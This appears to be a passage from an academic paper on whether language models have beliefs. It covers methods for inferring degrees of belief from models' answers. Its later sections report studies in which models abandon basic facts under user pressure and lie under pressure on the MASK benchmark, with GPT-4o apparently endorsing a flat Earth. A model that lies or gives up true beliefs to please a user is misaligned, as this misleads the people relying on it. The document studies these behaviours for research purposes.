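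Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation. But finding a state that represents "Ann misses the meeting" isn't enough for our purposes. As Chalmers points out, a system might represent the same proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition, with very different results. A representationalist would want a state that plays the right role when the model supposes that the train is late. Bonanno's representation theorem can't identify such a state, because it uses no facts about the agent's internal states.

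*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that language models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaningful words require. If that is right, a model's "yes" doesn't express a conditional, although the paper accepts that people can gain knowledge from what models write. Chalmers sets such disputes aside by defining a quasi-belief as whatever a system's behaviour allows us to interpret it as believing, whether or not it really believes anything. A ranking that fits the model's answers could then give its quasi-beliefs.

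### Systems that mainly talk

These theories are harder to apply to a model that only answers questions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us infer the third. We can usually guess that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and then infer its beliefs from what it does. We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything.

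A model that tells a customer there are seats left on a full train may believe that there are seats and want to be accurate, or believe that the train is full and want to please the customer. Its reply fits both explanations. If it later says that the train is full, we have two conflicting statements and no independent way to tell which one expresses its belief. With a person, we might look for an action that contradicts what they said, but if a model only talks, all its actions are statements too.

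If a model can act, we can compare its actions with its statements. An agent that books tickets might say that a train has seats and then reserve a place on a later one. We still have to make assumptions about the agent's goals to infer its beliefs from that choice. A questioner can also specify the goal, for example by telling the model how much it would gain or lose from each choice. This works only if the model adopts the goal, which we can check by changing the gains and losses and seeing whether its choices change as they should.

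### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used this approach to test whether beliefs help predict what models do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, the unknown was whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf. In the third, it was which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

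For each case, they asked for 16 separate responses. These were the medical versions:

| Type of question | Number | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Probability report | 3 | Give a probability, choose a range, or choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Decide whether to recommend screening |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
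| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Decide whether to screen if missing a case is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as an unnecessary test |

If the model holds a belief about the patient, one number should explain all 16 responses. Smolin and Wilder call this number z. They can't observe it, so they infer it from the responses by assuming that the probability a model reports is equal to z on average, with some random variation. For each yes-or-no decision, they assume that:

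log-odds of yes = β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of t)

Here t is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β is a positive number that measures how sharply its answer depends on z. Suppose t is 0.2 and β is 2. If z is 0.5, the odds of belief are four times the odds at the threshold, so the odds of yes are 4², or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If z is 0.1, the probability of yes is about 16%. With a much larger β, the model would almost always say yes above the threshold and no below it.

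Smolin and Wilder estimated t and β from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred z from only the probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from only the decisions and used it to predict the probability reports. They measured success partly by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases with different responses in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their responses. Less capable models scored much lower.

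When Smolin and Wilder fitted the method to two of the three ways of framing a decision and tested it on the third, its predictions for the best models remained highly accurate. The same was true when they fitted it to two of the three domains and tested it on the third. Adding a second hidden number for each case made almost no difference. These results make it less likely that the method worked only because it was flexible enough to fit anything.

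For an interpretationist, this is good evidence that the best models have degrees of belief about these cases. The prompts specified the gains and losses, which reduces the problem of unknown goals. But accepting a bet in a prompt has no consequences for the model, so the decisions are still only text. The results also don't show that a belief about the patient exists inside the model before anyone asks. Each prompt included the patient's profile and told the model to reason before answering, so the model could have worked out a similar risk from scratch each of the 16 times. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and deny that the models believe anything.

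### A noisy number and an exact belief set

Smolin and Wilder's method tolerates mistakes better than an answer table does. If a model gives one odd response out of 16, the estimate of z may change a little, and the other 15 responses can still be easy to predict.

But z leaves out how the model's beliefs fit together. One of the Werewolf cases has eight players, two of whom are werewolves. The model takes the position of Alex, who knows he is not a werewolf and has learned from the game that Kai wasn't one either. Any two of the other six players could be the werewolves, which gives 15 possible pairs. Smolin and Wilder asked about only one player, Jamie, who is in five of the pairs. A model that thinks all the pairs are equally likely would have a z of 1/3.

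Another model could have the same z but suspect that if Jamie is a werewolf, Casey is the other one. The two models might give the same 16 responses about Jamie, but they would differ on "if Jamie is a werewolf, is Casey?" and therefore on whom to watch after the group voted Jamie out.

With a single yes-or-no unknown, conditionals add almost nothing, because supposing that Jamie is a werewolf settles the only question. A table about Jamie alone can break an axiom by contradicting itself under one supposition, but it can't break axiom 7 or 8 if the beliefs under each supposition are in order. So we can't tell from Smolin and Wilder's high scores whether a ranking would fit a model's answers about all 15 pairs. A questioner could use their method to test this by estimating a separate z for Casey under each supposition about the other players, but would still need a threshold or a rule such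 as Leitgeb's to turn those numbers into a belief set.

### Beliefs that change during reasoning

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether beliefs belong to the network or to a particular conversation. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about 30 cases in each domain, five times per case, without giving a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

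The choice of reasoning typically explained about half the variation in a model's answers to the same case, so the five answers that followed one piece of reasoning tended to be closer to each other than to the rest. From the same transcript of the game, a model might produce one line of reasoning that led to answers suspicious of Jamie and another that led to answers trusting her.

In a second experiment, they asked all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Responses that followed the same reasoning usually predicted one another better than responses that followed different reasoning, sometimes much better. But even responses that followed different reasoning typically predicted one another better than chance. The network therefore seems to start its conversations with similar beliefs, and each conversation then develops its own.

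If a model reasons afresh before every answer, the answers in a questioner's table may come from several different belief sets, even though every prompt began the same way. To study one set, the questioner can save a piece of reasoning and ask every question after an exact copy of it. They should average over many pieces of reasoning if they want to study the network. Neither model in this part of the study was among the most capable, so the effect may be different in stronger ones.

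### Core beliefs under pressure

A user can also change a model's answers by pressuring it without offering evidence, as Sokol and colleagues did. To test whether models protect some beliefs more than others, they chose five basic facts: that the Earth isn't flat, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid, not Barcelona, is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models in autumn 2025 and eight newer ones in February 2026, and ran each model five times on each fact.

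The user tried four kinds of pressure. Some messages argued that the model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing. Others appealed to friendship or trust, exploited the model's earlier concessions, or criticised how it argued. The researchers counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the false statement or suspended judgement, but not if it admitted uncertainty while still affirming the fact.

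Every model gave up a belief in at least one case. The older models usually did so within three to eight turns, often after appeals to friendship. Some newer models resisted those appeals but gave in after the user combined sceptical arguments with criticism of their replies. The most sensible response seems to be to keep the belief while admitting that one can't answer the argument, but no model did this.

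The study counted a failure if it happened in any of the five runs, so a model that gave in 20% of the time would be counted as failing 67% of the time if the runs were independent. The researchers didn't test people with the same conversations. They also acknowledge that a model might have been going along with the user without saying so. After agreeing that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described ships that recede into the distance without dipping below the horizon. We would expect this from someone who had changed their mind, but also from someone telling a story.

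How to interpret the result depends on whether the beliefs belong to the conversation or to the network. In the first case, a model that says the Earth is round at the start and doubts it eight turns later has changed its mind for bad reasons, but it need not have contradicted itself at any one time. If the beliefs belong to the network, they vary with the conversation, and we can attribute a settled belief about the Earth's shape to the network only for a specified range of prompts. For many purposes, ordinary questions asked without pressure would be a sensible range.

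### Consistency checks in a test for lying

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie, defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples includes a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, and neutral questions about the same fact.

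The researchers asked the model for each belief three times. For yes-or-no facts, they added two indirect questions about related details. If the answers disagreed, or the model didn't know, they recorded "no belief" and didn't count any false statement as a lie. Another language model interpreted the answers, and its final verdicts agreed with the researchers' on 86.4% of 150 examples.

This check is stricter with more questions. A model that picked yes or no at random would give five matching answers about 6% of the time. But a model that gave the same answer 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 59% of the time. "No belief" can therefore mean that a model has no view, or that it has a fairly stable view and made one mistake. Larger models passed the check more often. Unlike an answer table, the check contains no suppositions, so it can't show what a model would believe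 if the fact were otherwise.

The ten models in the main comparison lied in 27% to 63% of the examples when put under pressure. Those models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current ones. Among the models Ren and colleagues compared by size, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more.

These figures depend on the assumption that a belief carries over from the neutral conversation to the one with pressure. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* questions that assumption. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and calm expression, as if writing fiction. When the researchers told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it nearly always dropped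 the character. If the agent's words belong to a character in a story, comparing them with Gemini's own beliefs doesn't show that Gemini lied.

In another test, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise without strong evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was a mistake and not a lie.

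Asking a model about its belief in the same conversation where it was pressured would avoid comparing two different believers, but a lying model may repeat the lie. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues sent it a message meant to take it out of its role and asked whether its statement had been true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time. This supports most of the verdicts for this model, though the follow-up message could have changed what the model believed.
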